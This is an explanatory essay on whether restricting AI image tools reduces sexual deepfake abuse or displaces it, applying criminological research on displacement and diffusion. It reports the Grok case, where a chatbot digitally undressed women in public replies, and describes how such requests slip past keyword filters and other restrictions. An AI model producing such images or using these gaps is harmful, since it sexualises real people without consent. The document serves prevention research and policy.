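# Does restricting image generation tools prevent abuse or only displace it?

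## Which tools are used for this abuse, and what does it mean to restrict them?

A sexual deepfake is a sexual or nude image or video of a real person, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) without that person's consent. Sexual deepfakes came to public notice in December 2017, when members of a Reddit forum used face-swapping software to put famous women's faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. Women and girls are still the main targets. Making a deepfake now takes much less effort. Nudify tools are websites, apps or chat bots that turn an ordinary photo into a nude or sexual one, and someone with no technical skill can use them to produce a fake within minutes. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that nudify websites get more than 40 million unique visitors a month. When the person in the picture is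 under eighteen, the image is also child sexual abuse material, and stricter laws apply.

Companies, app stores and legislatures have responded by blocking particular ways of making or spreading such images. Some users may then stop, while others find another way. Criminologists call these outcomes prevention and displacement, and have studied them for decades in crimes such as burglary and car theft. How much good a restriction does depends on how much of each it produces, and working that out requires some knowledge of the tools.

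### One photo, four steps

A man who wants a fake nude of a colleague has to get a picture of her, get a tool, and run the tool on the picture. To share the result, he also has to send or post it. He can usually get the picture from a social media profile, but for years the tool was an obstacle. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan, recounts that face-swap programs required substantial technical expertise, which limited the practice to skilled users.

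A nudify website removes most of the work of getting and running the tool. A chatbot inside a social network can combine all four steps into one. This happened around New Year 2026, when users of X had its chatbot, Grok, digitally undress women in public replies. The photo, the tool and the audience were already on X. Combining the steps makes the abuse easier, but it also gives one company control of them all. When the steps are separate, different companies control them, and each can block only its own.

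### The routes

The man in the example has about five routes open to him, and they differ mainly in who can see what he is doing.

An abuser might try a general chatbot or photo editor. These usually use a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can inspect each request, refuse it and ban the user. The requests tend to look like ordinary photo editing. In the Grok case, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) found that users mostly sexualized a picture of an existing person and seldom needed to ask for an explicit image from scratch. Changes of outfit made up 54.1% of the abuse, and another 28.4% transferred a costume from a second picture. A filter that looks only for explicit words will miss much of this.

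Nudify websites, apps and messaging bots are built for this abuse. The most detailed study of the websites, *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025), examined 20 of them in July 2024, following the steps a customer would take from arrival to account deletion. The researchers uploaded no photos, for ethical reasons, so their findings cover what the sites advertise, not what they deliver. Nineteen specialized in undressing women, and nine offered to place the person in a sexual scene. Half mentioned that the user needed the subject's consent, but none tried to verify it. On the automated sites' cheapest paid plans, an image cost 31 cents on average, ranging from six cents to a dollar.

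Some of these services offer free use, but what a person can do without paying may be limited. *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps* (Bernard, 2025) reports that 26 of the 29 apps examined by Kaylee Williams, a doctoral candidate at Columbia Journalism School, had a free trial or a free tier. Eight of the sites in the study by Gibson and colleagues offered free nudes, and all eight blurred or heavily watermarked the result.

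Face-swap apps paste one person's face onto another's body. They have many innocent uses, which makes them awkward to ban as a class. Mai and colleagues describe a test in which researchers tried to put a face into a nude image using 155 face-swap services. The attempt worked on 70% of them, and guardrails blocked it on the rest.

With more skill, the man could run the software himself. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, change and run without the developer controlling or seeing what they do. Users often combine it with a LoRA, a small add-on file that adapts an image model to a particular person, style or act. Twenty photographs can be enough to make one. Each part can also be harmless on its own. Mai and colleagues give the example of a general editing model and a LoRA of one individual, which become an abuse generator only when a user combines them.

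Finally, he can ask somebody else to make the image. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 282,154 comments posted on 4chan between June and November 2025 and counted 17,702 requests for an image. Only 62 requests, or 0.4%, received a reply containing an image or a resource for making one. The true rate may be higher, because the count leaves out images that were sent privately or posted without replying to the request. Still, asking strangers to do it for free looks like a poor substitute for a tool. Paying works better, and one of the 20 nudify websites employed human "experts" and charged $20 an image.

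The routes share some of the same technology. Many nudify websites state that they run on open-source models, and five of the 20 sold access to their own system so that other sites could offer it under a new name. A dozen sites may therefore depend on one supplier, so counting the sites removed can exaggerate how much capacity has been lost.

### Where a restriction can act

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the whole system using more than a hundred sources. It sorts the technologies into 11 categories with five roles: creating the images, distributing them, helping people discover the tools and the results, supplying infrastructure, and handling money. The table shows the main points where somebody could intervene alongside the routes.

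| Point of restriction | What it involves | Routes it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A developer removes sexual or abusive images before training a model | Every route that uses the new model; none that uses older ones |
| Refusals | A provider blocks requests or results and bans users | Chatbots, editors and face-swap services whose owners cooperate |
| Paywalls | A provider reserves image tools for paying accounts | Chatbots and editors |
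| App stores | Apple or Google removes an app | Nudify and face-swap apps, and the app versions of chatbots |
| Advertising and search | Platforms reject advertisements and search engines bury results | Nudify websites, apps and bots, mainly for new customers |
| Payments and hosting | Card companies, cloud firms and sign-in providers withdraw service | Commercial nudify and face-swap services, and some paid commissions |
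| Model repositories | A public library of models deletes those that depict real people | Open-weight models with LoRAs, and people who use them to fill requests |
| Law | A legislature bans making, sharing or supplying the means | Any route, depending on the act it names |

Restrictions at each point leave gaps. Researchers have found that models can generate child abuse imagery even after developers filtered the training data. One model often has several interfaces, so a paywall on a chatbot may leave the same model free to use through a website or phone app. Advertising bans miss customers referred by other customers. Eight of the 20 nudify websites paid affiliates for referrals, and the six that disclosed a rate paid 25% to 50% of the resulting revenue.

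Of the 20 sites, 17 took cryptocurrency and five took nothing else, so card companies could not cut off payments to those five. Hosting is more concentrated. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudify websites by the publication Indicator, in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and Google's sign-in service worked on 53. Two or three companies could disrupt most of that sample, at least until the operators found other suppliers.

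### Making an image and sharing it

Laws differ over which act they forbid. The main federal statute in the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of adults without consent, whether real or synthetic, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not criminalize making or possessing them, so the man in the example does not break that law if he makes the fake nude and keeps it on his laptop, though he may break a state law. In England and Wales, making it is an offense, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 also criminalized the generators.

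American states have also mostly targeted individuals. Of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues read, five explicitly targeted technology companies or developers. Minnesota added another in May 2026, which forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify a picture of an identifiable person. That law exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user and does not cover the underlying models, so it mainly restricts point-and-click tools and leaves do-it-yourself methods largely unrestricted.

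The distinction between making and sharing images matters for evidence as well as for law. A takedown rule can reduce an image's audience without preventing anyone from making it, while a chatbot's refusal can prevent the image from being made. Researchers can count public posts but have no comparable way to count files on private computers, so a fall in posts could mean that people are making fewer images or that they have become more discreet. Gibson and colleagues treat making an image as a form of sexual abuse even if it is never shared, and sharing it also exposes the woman pictured to everyone who sees it.

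### Displacement, diffusion and net effect

Displacement is offending that moves because somebody blocked one way of doing it. Hamilton-Smith, in *Anticipated Consequences*, a paper on measuring burglary projects for the British Home Office, lists six forms. Applied to image abuse, they look like this:

- Place: after the model repository Civitai banned models of real people in spring 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another repository.
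- Time: a user whose account is under a one-month suspension waits and then resumes.
- Target: a filter recognizes celebrities, so the user turns to a picture of a neighbor.
- Method: a chatbot refuses, and the user goes to a nudify website.
- Offense: a user who cannot make a fake nude shares a real intimate picture of the same person instead.
- Offender: a court shuts down the operator of a nudify service, and a new operator takes over the customers.

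Journalists at 404 Media documented the Civitai case; the other examples are hypothetical. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for American police, would not count the last example as displacement, because it uses that word only for offenders who adapt so that they can continue. It calls a change of offender "replacement".

Displacement can make the abuse less harmful or more harmful. If users move from realistic videos to crude stills that fool nobody, criminologists would call the displacement benign. They would call it malign if users moved from public replies, which a victim can find and report, to a private group that she never learns about.

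A measure can also reduce crime beyond the places, people, offenses or times it covers. Clarke and Weisburd called this "diffusion of benefits" in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*. At the University of Surrey, for instance, crime fell in three car parks with new security cameras and also in a fourth that the cameras did not cover. The equivalent here would be a well-publicized ban on one nudify app that led people to give up face-swap apps too.

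The net effect puts these movements together:

net effect = fall on the blocked route − rise it causes elsewhere + fall it causes elsewhere

Suppose a chatbot's new refusals stop 100 fake nudes a day. As a result, nudify websites produce 50 more and face-swap apps produce 10 fewer. The net reduction is 60 a day, but the chatbot's owner can see only the 100. The net figure also counts every image equally, so a benign or malign shift has to be weighed separately.

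### The two answers

People who expect displacement argue that refusing a request doesn't change what the user wants, and that substitutes are cheap and easy to find. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. On this view, a restriction mostly inconveniences people with legitimate uses, and it may push the abuse away from companies that can see and report it, towards private computers and encrypted groups. Hamilton-Smith describes the general form of this argument, in which blocking an opportunity protects one target at one moment and leaves the offender as determined as before. Those who hold this view would rather work on changing the attitudes that make the abuse attractive, because they expect people who still want to commit it to find another tool.

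People who expect restrictions to prevent abuse argue that much offending is opportunistic, committed by people who take an easy chance but have no strong desire to offend. A man who would type a request into an app already on his phone may not look for a website he distrusts, pay it and upload a photo of his colleague, or spend an evening learning to run a model. Each added step deters some people, and the restriction succeeds if it deters enough of them, even though the most determined carry on. Supporters of this view can also point to the thousands of requests on 4chan. The people who posted them could have looked for a nudify website or a tutorial, but at that moment they were asking a stranger to make the image.

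## Why would closing one route stop anyone who could take another?

The two answers rest on different explanations of crime. In one, the offender is the cause, so the amount of crime depends on how many people want to commit it and how strongly they want to. In the other, the situation is also a cause, so the amount also depends on how many easy opportunities people come across.

### A fixed motive

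In *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis*, Gabor (1981) links displacement to a "hydraulic" model of crime. In this model, offenders respond compulsively to biological, psychological, economic or social conditions. A better lock changes none of these conditions, so it can divert crime but not reduce it. However, each form of displacement that Thomas Reppetto identified in 1976 requires the offender to travel further, wait or learn a new method. Even under the hydraulic model, then, the offender's mobility and flexibility limit displacement.

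Those limits are weak when a close substitute is available. A burglar who gives up on one neighborhood has to get to know another, but a man whose usual nudify website disappears can find another in a few minutes. The new site may charge about the same and even run on the same supplier's system. He doesn't have to be acting under compulsion to switch. Gabor notes that a calculating offender would also move, because he responds to changes in costs and benefits, and in this case the costs have barely changed.

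A study that finds no displacement may have missed it. Clarke and Weisburd quote the criminologist Ken Pease, who argues that if some thwarted burglars turn to robbery, some to check fraud and some to drug dealing, the effect is lost in the normal variation in crime rates, and even total displacement would go unnoticed. Former users of one chatbot would be just as hard to count if they scattered across dozens of websites, private groups and home computers.

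### Opportunity as a cause

In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a paper for the British Home Office, Felson and Clarke (1998) argue that opportunity helps cause crime, rather than only deciding where and when it happens. Nobody can commit a crime without the physical means, so they argue that opportunity is as much a "root cause" as anything in the offender's background. They also report that no evaluation had found complete displacement. In one of their examples, a shop that makes stealing easy increases theft because more people steal and each thief steals more efficiently. A one-click nudify tool could likewise increase both the number of users and the number of images each makes.

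Some of their evidence comes from experiments on minor dishonesty. In the 1920s, American researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about it and steal coins. Only a few children resisted every temptation, and most were dishonest some of the time. Stealing a coin is very different from sexual abuse, so the experiments support only the general point that a person's willingness to misbehave varies with the occasion.

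Felson and Clarke describe an offender who thinks before he acts, but only briefly and with poor information. He thinks more about the immediate pleasure and the risk of being stopped on the spot than about eventual punishment. If image abusers reason this way, a refusal or a payment page could deter more of them than such a small obstacle would suggest, because they meet it at the moment of temptation.

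Opportunity theorists disagree about displacement. Routine activity theory, as Clarke and Weisburd explain it, holds that the volume of crime depends on suitable targets and capable guardians as much as on likely offenders. Fewer targets or more guardians should therefore reduce crime, and the theory doesn't require that crime to reappear elsewhere. The rational choice perspective takes a middle position, that displacement depends on whether another crime would give offenders roughly the same benefits without a disproportionate increase in risk or effort.

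Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, call the particular opportunities, costs and benefits of a crime its "choice-structuring properties". Displacement is likely between crimes with similar properties and unlikely between crimes that differ in ways that matter to the offender. When Germany began to enforce helmet laws, for instance, motorcycle thefts fell without any substantial shift to cars or bicycles. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that neither offered the thrill of a motorcycle, that cars were generally more secure, and that bicycles were more limited as transport.

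People are more likely to switch to another image tool if it is similar in properties such as price, skill required, time, the risk of leaving a payment record, the realism of the result and the audience. Two nudify websites may match on all of these, so closing one should displace most of its customers to the other. Closing every point-and-click tool at once would leave a much less similar alternative, which is learning to run a model at home. A man who used Grok to humiliate a woman in front of her followers could make the picture on his laptop instead, but he would have to post it himself for others to see it.

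### The British gas case

In *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988), Clarke and his colleague Pat Mayhew looked for evidence in suicide, which most people attribute to deep personal motives. They argued that if removing one method reduces the total number of suicides, the fixed-motive account fails in a case where it looks especially plausible.

The coal gas once used in British homes contained poisonous carbon monoxide. During the 1960s, suppliers began to make gas from oil, which lowered the carbon monoxide content. From 1968 they replaced it with natural gas from the North Sea, which contains none. They made both changes to save money, not to prevent suicide. Felson and Clarke reproduce Clarke and Mayhew's yearly suicide figures for England and Wales. The last column of the table is the total minus gas suicides.

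| Year | All suicides | By domestic gas | By other methods |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1959 | 5,207 | 2,594 | 2,613 |
| 1960 | 5,112 | 2,499 | 2,613 |
| 1961 | 5,200 | 2,379 | 2,821 |
| 1962 | 5,588 | 2,469 | 3,119 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | 2,368 | 3,346 |
| 1964 | 5,566 | 2,088 | 3,478 |
| 1965 | 5,161 | 1,702 | 3,459 |
| 1966 | 4,994 | 1,593 | 3,401 |
| 1967 | 4,711 | 1,336 | 3,375 |
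| 1968 | 4,584 | 988 | 3,596 |
| 1969 | 4,326 | 790 | 3,536 |
| 1970 | 3,940 | 511 | 3,429 |
| 1971 | 3,945 | 346 | 3,599 |
| 1972 | 3,770 | 197 | 3,573 |
| 1973 | 3,823 | 143 | 3,680 |
| 1974 | 3,899 | 50 | 3,849 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | 23 | 3,670 |
| 1976 | 3,816 | 14 | 3,802 |
| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

Between 1963 and 1975, the annual number of gas suicides fell by 2,345 and the number by other methods rose by 324, so the total fell by 2,021. Even if all 324 additional people would otherwise have used gas, displacement canceled only about 14% of the fall. Felson and Clarke's explanation is that gas was already in most homes and took no preparation, while the alternatives were less often fatal or demanded planning, equipment or more resolve.

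The rise in the last column is the obvious objection. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, found that gas suicides fell markedly in both sexes and every age group as the carbon monoxide content fell, but that suicides by other methods generally rose, in some groups by a lot. The displacement estimate also depends on the years chosen. From 1958 to 1977, gas suicides fell by 2,629 and other suicides rose by 1,275, which would put displacement as high as 48%.

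But much of that rise came too early for the gas supply to explain it. Between 1958 and 1963, suicides by other methods increased by 685 while gas suicides fell by only 269, so at least 416 of the additional deaths must have had another cause. Kreitman and Platt (1984), in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, point to the economy, having found a correlation of 0.88 (where 1 is a perfect match) between unemployment and suicide by other methods from 1955 to 1980. This makes a rising background rate plausible but doesn't prove it, because two series that both climb for 25 years will correlate even if neither affects the other. Kreitman and Platt also call the link complex and probably largely indirect.

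Results in other countries were less clear. Total suicides did not fall in the same way in Scotland or the Netherlands when carbon monoxide was removed from their gas. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, conclude that other forms of suicide were rising there at the same time and hid the benefit. That may be right, but the totals would look much the same if people had switched methods. In the United States, *The Effects of Detoxification of Domestic Gas on Suicide* (1990) reports displacement to car exhaust among men, but not among women, during a decade when car ownership was growing.

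Officials may also have begun to record more suicides as deaths of undetermined intent, but that would explain only part of the British fall. Figures that a minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1977) show 1,377 undetermined deaths in England and Wales in 1975. Adding all of them to that year's suicides gives 5,070, which is still 644 below the 1963 suicide total without any undetermined deaths. Only seven of the 1,377 involved domestic gas, so reclassification doesn't explain the near-disappearance of gas suicides.

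Gas is a favorable case for prevention. The change was permanent and eventually reached most of the country, and nobody kept selling the old product nearby. A suicidal crisis may also pass while the means are out of reach, whereas someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague can look again next week. The case shows that people with a strong motive don't always find another method, but it doesn't show how many would switch from one website to another.

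### Benign and malign displacement

An early critic of the gas argument, writing in New Society (1973), thought that suicidal people had changed methods. Attempts by self-poisoning were increasing, and doctors could treat those more successfully. If so, attempts were displaced, but lives were still saved.

This would be benign displacement, which Robert Barr and Ken Pease described in 1990. Clarke and Weisburd summarize Barr and Pease as saying that displacement can also be benign if it spreads victimization more fairly across a community.

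Suppose a chatbot's refusals prevent 100 images, and its former users then make 40 elsewhere. The refusals have increased the total harm only if the 40 replacements are, on average, more than two and a half times as harmful as the images prevented. This could happen if, for example, the chatbot would have made obvious fakes in swimwear and the replacements are realistic sexual videos that reach the victim's workplace. But anyone who argues that the refusals increased harm has to show that the replacements are that much worse, not just that they exist. CREST, a British research center on security threats, reviewed studies of crime deterrence and found that they underreported this comparison between the harm a measure prevents and the harm it produces.

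How evenly harm is spread is a poor test for image abuse. Spreading burglaries across a town can relieve the few households that burglars hit repeatedly. But if users switched from making fakes of one actress to making fakes of fifty of their classmates, few people would call the change benign, even though the burden would be more evenly spread.

### How a measure can reach beyond its target

One of the two mechanisms Clarke and Weisburd propose for diffusion of benefits is deterrence, in which offenders overestimate how far a measure reaches. A bus company in the north of England put working cameras on two of its 80 double-decker buses and dummies on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. The company had shown a camera bus at local schools, and cases of vandals being identified from the recordings had been well publicized, so children knew that the cameras worked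 but not which buses had them. After Caller-ID became available in parts of New Jersey, annoying phone calls fell by about 20%, although only 1% or 2% of customers had the device and callers could not tell which customers those were.

The other mechanism is discouragement, in which the offender decides that the crime is no longer worth the trouble, even without fear of arrest. On one British housing estate, many burglars were after the cash in coin-fed gas and electricity meters. A prevention project removed the meters only from homes that had already been burgled, yet the risk fell across the estate. The proposed explanation is that a burglar could no longer pick a home at random and expect to find cash. Pease, who evaluated the project, saw the removals as one effective part of a larger package, so the fall can't be attributed to them alone.

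A chatbot's refusals could reduce abuse elsewhere in two ways. A user who loses his account may assume that other services also keep records and report people. Another user may try a few alternatives, find dead links and blurred previews, and give up.

The two effects should last for different lengths of time. Exaggerated fear lasts only until offenders learn the truth, as drivers did in some drunk-driving crackdowns. Clarke and Weisburd called for research on how offenders get such information, whether from the news, from associates or by trying things out. Image abusers who swap advice on a forum might correct a false impression within a day. Discouragement can last longer because it persists as long as the alternatives are troublesome to use.

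### A thousand users

The measured effect of closing one route depends heavily on whether one counts users or images, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 users, 600 use only a free one-click tool and make one image each. Another 300 would also pay and make two each. The remaining 100 would run their own model and make 20 each. Together they make 600 + 600 + 2,000 = 3,200 images.

Now somebody closes the free tool. We first assume that the 600 casual users give up and the other 400 make as many images as before.

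| What one counts | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Offenders | 1,000 | 400 | 60% |
| Images | 3,200 | 2,600 | 19% |
| Victims, if each user depicts one person whom nobody else depicts | 1,000 | 400 | 60% |
| Victims, if every image depicts a different person | 3,200 | 2,600 | 19% |
| Victims, if the 100 heaviest users all depict the same ten celebrities and each other user depicts one person of his own | 910 | 310 | 66% |

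The closure stops three in five offenders but fewer than one in five images, because the 100 heaviest users make most of the images. A company that counts banned accounts could therefore call the closure a success while a researcher who counts images calls it a disappointment, both using accurate figures. The share of victims spared by closing the casual tool depends on whom the heavy users depict, and is large if they make many pictures of the same few people but small if they keep finding new ones.

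Displacement can reduce or cancel the effect of closing a route. Suppose half of the casual users move to a paid website. If they still make one image each, the closure prevents 300 images. If they make two each, as the existing customers do, they produce 600, and the number of images stays the same even though 300 people have stopped. Far fewer people could cancel the gain by taking the most productive route. If 30 casual users, 5% of the group, learned to run a model and made 20 images each, they would also produce 600.

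They might not make that many. Felson and Clarke's example of a badly designed shop suggests that an efficient method leads each offender to commit more offences. But the existing heavy users may make 20 images because they are unusually keen, and a newcomer who was content with one might remain so. Diffusion would reduce the total. If the closure also put off 30 of the 300 paying users, it would prevent another 60 images.

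The example also assumes that everyone stays in the group where they started. Felson and Clarke observe that a successful break-in may encourage the offender to return, and some heavy users may have begun with a single free image. Closing the easy tool would then also prevent images later. If 30 of the 600 casual users would otherwise have gone on to make 20 images each, the closure would prevent another 600 images, as many as it prevented at the start.

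## What have studies of crime in the physical world found?

Researchers have looked for displacement of burglary, robbery, drug dealing and similar crimes in more than a hundred evaluations. Most found little of it, and many found that crime also fell in nearby areas. But a very large experiment in Bogotá found signs that crime rose nearby. Few researchers have checked whether offenders changed their methods, which is the form of displacement closest to switching image tools.

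### How to count crime that moves

The usual design needs three places: a treated area, a nearby area where offenders might go instead, and a control area that the measure shouldn't affect. A researcher counts the crimes in each, before and after. Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson combined these counts into one number, the weighted displacement quotient, in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* (2003):

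weighted displacement quotient = (D1/C1 − D0/C0) ÷ (T1/C1 − T0/C0)

T is the count in the treated area, D the count in the nearby area and C the count in the control area, with 0 for before and 1 for after. The denominator measures how the treated area changed relative to the control area, and the numerator measures the same change for the nearby area.

Suppose police patrol a few streets more heavily. Burglaries there fall from 100 to 60, burglaries in the surrounding streets rise from 80 to 90, and burglaries in the control area stay at 400. The top half of the quotient is 90/400 − 80/400 = 0.025 and the bottom half is 60/400 − 100/400 = −0.1, so the quotient is −0.25. The patrolled streets had 40 fewer burglaries and the surrounding streets had 10 more, so displacement canceled a quarter of the gain and the patrols prevented 30 burglaries overall.

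A quotient of −1 means that displacement cancels the whole gain. Below −1, crime rises more in the nearby area than it falls in the treated area, so the intervention has made things worse. A value above 0 means that crime also fell nearby, which is called diffusion, and a value above 1 means that it fell more there than in the treated area. These interpretations hold only if crime fell in the treated area. If crime rose in both areas, both halves of the formula would be positive, and the quotient would be positive too, as it is for diffusion. Bowers and Johnson therefore attribute displacement to a project only where crime fell in its target area.

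The result also depends heavily on the control area, which is used to estimate what would have happened without the patrols. The next table keeps the treated and nearby counts from the example and changes only the control area's count after the patrols began.

| Control area, before and after | Fall in treated area, relative to trend | Rise nearby, relative to trend | Quotient | Burglaries prevented overall |
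|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 to 360 | 30 | 18 | −0.60 | 12 |
| 400 to 400 | 40 | 10 | −0.25 | 30 |
| 400 to 440 | 50 | 2 | −0.04 | 48 |

Displacement canceled 60% of the gain if burglary was falling by 10% everywhere, but only 4% if it was rising by 10%. A poor choice of control can therefore make serious displacement look negligible.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* uses data from a real project in a deprived neighborhood in Lancashire, England. Police and their partners combined law enforcement with better lighting and fencing and work with young people. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 in the area around it, while they rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The guide gives a quotient of 0.411, but its own formula and counts yield 0.26. Both values are positive, and the guide's estimate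 of about 131 crimes prevented is correct, with about 104 in the target area and 27 around it.

### What the reviews found

Because a single project can succeed or fail for local reasons, criminologists have also pooled evaluations of many projects. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular offenses harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to change offenders. Each evaluation allowed at least one check for side effects, and many allowed several, such as one for crime in neighboring streets and another for other kinds of offense. Displacement appeared in 26% of the 574 checks and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

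The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by type of displacement. Its counts total 572, and the last row below combines every type except place.

| What might have changed | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offense | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
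| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All types | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |
| All except place | 300 | 84 (28%) | 52 (17%) |

Displacement and diffusion were nearly tied overall because of the checks on place. Displacement was more common in every other row of the table, and across those rows together it appeared in 28% of checks, compared with 17% for diffusion. Switching from a chatbot to a nudify website is a change of method, so the figures for place, the most encouraging in the table, are the least relevant to it. The row for method covers only 49 checks, and Guerette and Bowers judged most of the studies behind them too poorly designed to give a reliable estimate.

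The 26% figure is the share of checks in which something looked like displacement, not the share of crime that moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence in each check was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. An increase nearby could count as displacement even if it was a coincidence, and a real increase could be missed if the numbers were small.

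Guerette and Bowers had enough data from 13 of the evaluations to estimate a net effect, counting only displacement from place to place. When displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the direct gain, so the projects still reduced crime. Older reviews had reached similar conclusions by simpler methods. In 1993, John Eck found substantial displacement in only three of 33 studies, and a year later René Hesseling found none in 22 of 55.

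CREST's more recent review, which covers studies published up to March 2021, found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it, or 55%, about twice the rate in Guerette and Bowers. Part of the gap may come from counting studies rather than individual checks. A study that checks for displacement four times and finds it once counts as one positive study out of one, but only one positive check out of four.

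CREST also concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement, because 30 of the 33 studies that tried to measure diffusion found it. This comparison is weaker than it looks. Crime counts from a nearby area can show either a rise or a fall, so most of the 69 studies that looked for displacement could probably have detected diffusion too. If all of them could, the rate of diffusion would be at most 43% (30 of 69). Researchers may also have been more likely to say they were measuring diffusion after seeing crime fall nearby.

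### Reviews of policing

Several reviews cover police work, where studies tend to be stronger because police can assign patrols to some places and not others. In 2011 Bowers and colleagues combined 16 evaluations of projects such as directed patrols and crackdowns. Crime fell in the treated areas, and diffusion of the benefit to surrounding areas was at least as likely as displacement. Diffusion was most likely where police analyzed the local problem before designing a response, an approach called problem-oriented policing.

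*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) covers 78 tests of concentrated policing in small high-crime places, 62 of which reported noteworthy reductions in crime. Overall, the benefits spread to the surrounding area. The direct effect was smaller in randomized experiments than in other studies, though still statistically significant, which suggests that weaker study designs somewhat exaggerate the effect.

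The newest large review, *Police stops to reduce crime* (Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues, 2023), estimates that stopping and questioning people on the street reduced crime by 13% in treated areas and by 7% in nearby ones. Only one of its 40 studies was a randomized trial, and the people whom police stopped had worse mental and physical health and reported engaging in more delinquency. Petersen and colleagues therefore hesitate to recommend the practice, despite the estimated reduction in nearby areas.

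Results are less favorable for larger areas. Cody Telep and colleagues (2014) looked for displacement and diffusion after measures that covered whole neighborhoods or more. *A location discrete choice model of crime* summarizes their pooled result, from 20 studies, as no significant overall evidence of either. This counts against the view that most crime reappears elsewhere, but it doesn't support the hope that benefits spread to nearby areas. The same paper describes a trial in Philadelphia in which patrols at violent hot spots prevented a net 53 violent crimes over 12 weeks, after the researchers allowed for displacement.

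The agreement among these reviews is less impressive than their number, because they share some of the same studies.

### A study designed to catch displacement

*Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2006) reports a 1990s study in Jersey City, New Jersey, that was designed mainly to look for displacement, while most evaluations checked neighboring streets only as an afterthought. The researchers chose one site with a concentrated drug trade and another with concentrated street prostitution. Each adjoined an area with little of the same activity, so newcomers would be easy to see. Police then worked intensively in the two sites and left the surrounding areas alone. Observers recorded what happened on the streets so that the study would not rely only on reported crimes, and researchers interviewed 98 people whom police had arrested.

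The drug dealing and prostitution also fell in the neighboring areas, rather than moving there. One reason offenders gave for staying was that other offenders already controlled the alternative places, so moving was dangerous. But some had found new ways to carry on in the same place. These methods often took more effort because they had to avoid the police, and the researchers thought the extra effort might itself reduce crime.

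After street closures and intensive policing in one area of London, researchers similarly found little evidence that women working in street prostitution had relocated. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that many were not committed to the trade and had entered it because it was an easy way to make money, and that many gave it up when it became harder.

However, some offenders say they keep trying after a setback. Bennett and Wright (1984) asked burglars what they did when something prevented a break-in, and 43% said they would look for another opportunity. Some of the others took the setback as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day. This is weak evidence about net effects, since a burglar who stops for a day may return the next morning, but it is consistent with only some people persisting.

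### Bogotá

In 2016, Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the city government of Bogotá, Colombia, to test the optimistic view on a much larger scale than earlier studies had. The experiment, reported in *Place-based interventions at scale* (2019), randomized 1,919 street segments, each a stretch of road between two intersections. For eight months, police increased their daily patrol time on 756 of them from about 92 minutes to about 169. The city also assigned 201 segments to receive better municipal services, such as lighting and clean-up. Some segments received both, and many received neither.

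The researchers had crime records for every street in the city. They compared control streets within 250 meters of a treated street, those 250 to 500 meters away, and those farther away. This let them look for displacement beyond the next block and use the more distant streets as a control less likely to be affected by the treatment.

Blattman and colleagues estimate that the measures prevented only about 100 reported crimes in total on the treated streets. Their best estimate for the whole city is an increase of about 800 crimes, or 2%. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the data do appear to exclude a large benefit. The 2019 version of the study rules out a citywide reduction of more than 2–3%, and the version published in 2021 puts the limit at 2%.

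Taken literally, these estimates imply about 900 additional crimes on nearby streets, nine for each one prevented. Displacement is unlikely to explain an increase that large, because 100 prevented crimes would not normally turn into 900. Some of the increase is probably due to chance. It is safer to conclude that doubling patrols did little to reduce the city's total crime, and that the crimes prevented on treated streets may well have happened elsewhere instead.

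A smaller study could easily miss such an effect. There were 77,848 streets outside the experiment but within 250 meters of its streets. If all 900 additional crimes had been spread evenly over them, there would have been about one for every 86 streets in eight months, too few to detect by watching the few blocks around a dozen hot spots.

The citywide estimate was 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent ones. Neither change was significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief's motive lasts, so he can steal somewhere else, while a violent impulse may pass if police are there at the time. They point to similar patterns in Mexico, where drug trafficking shifted to neighboring municipalities when enforcement increased, and in India, where drunk drivers took other roads to avoid police checkpoints.

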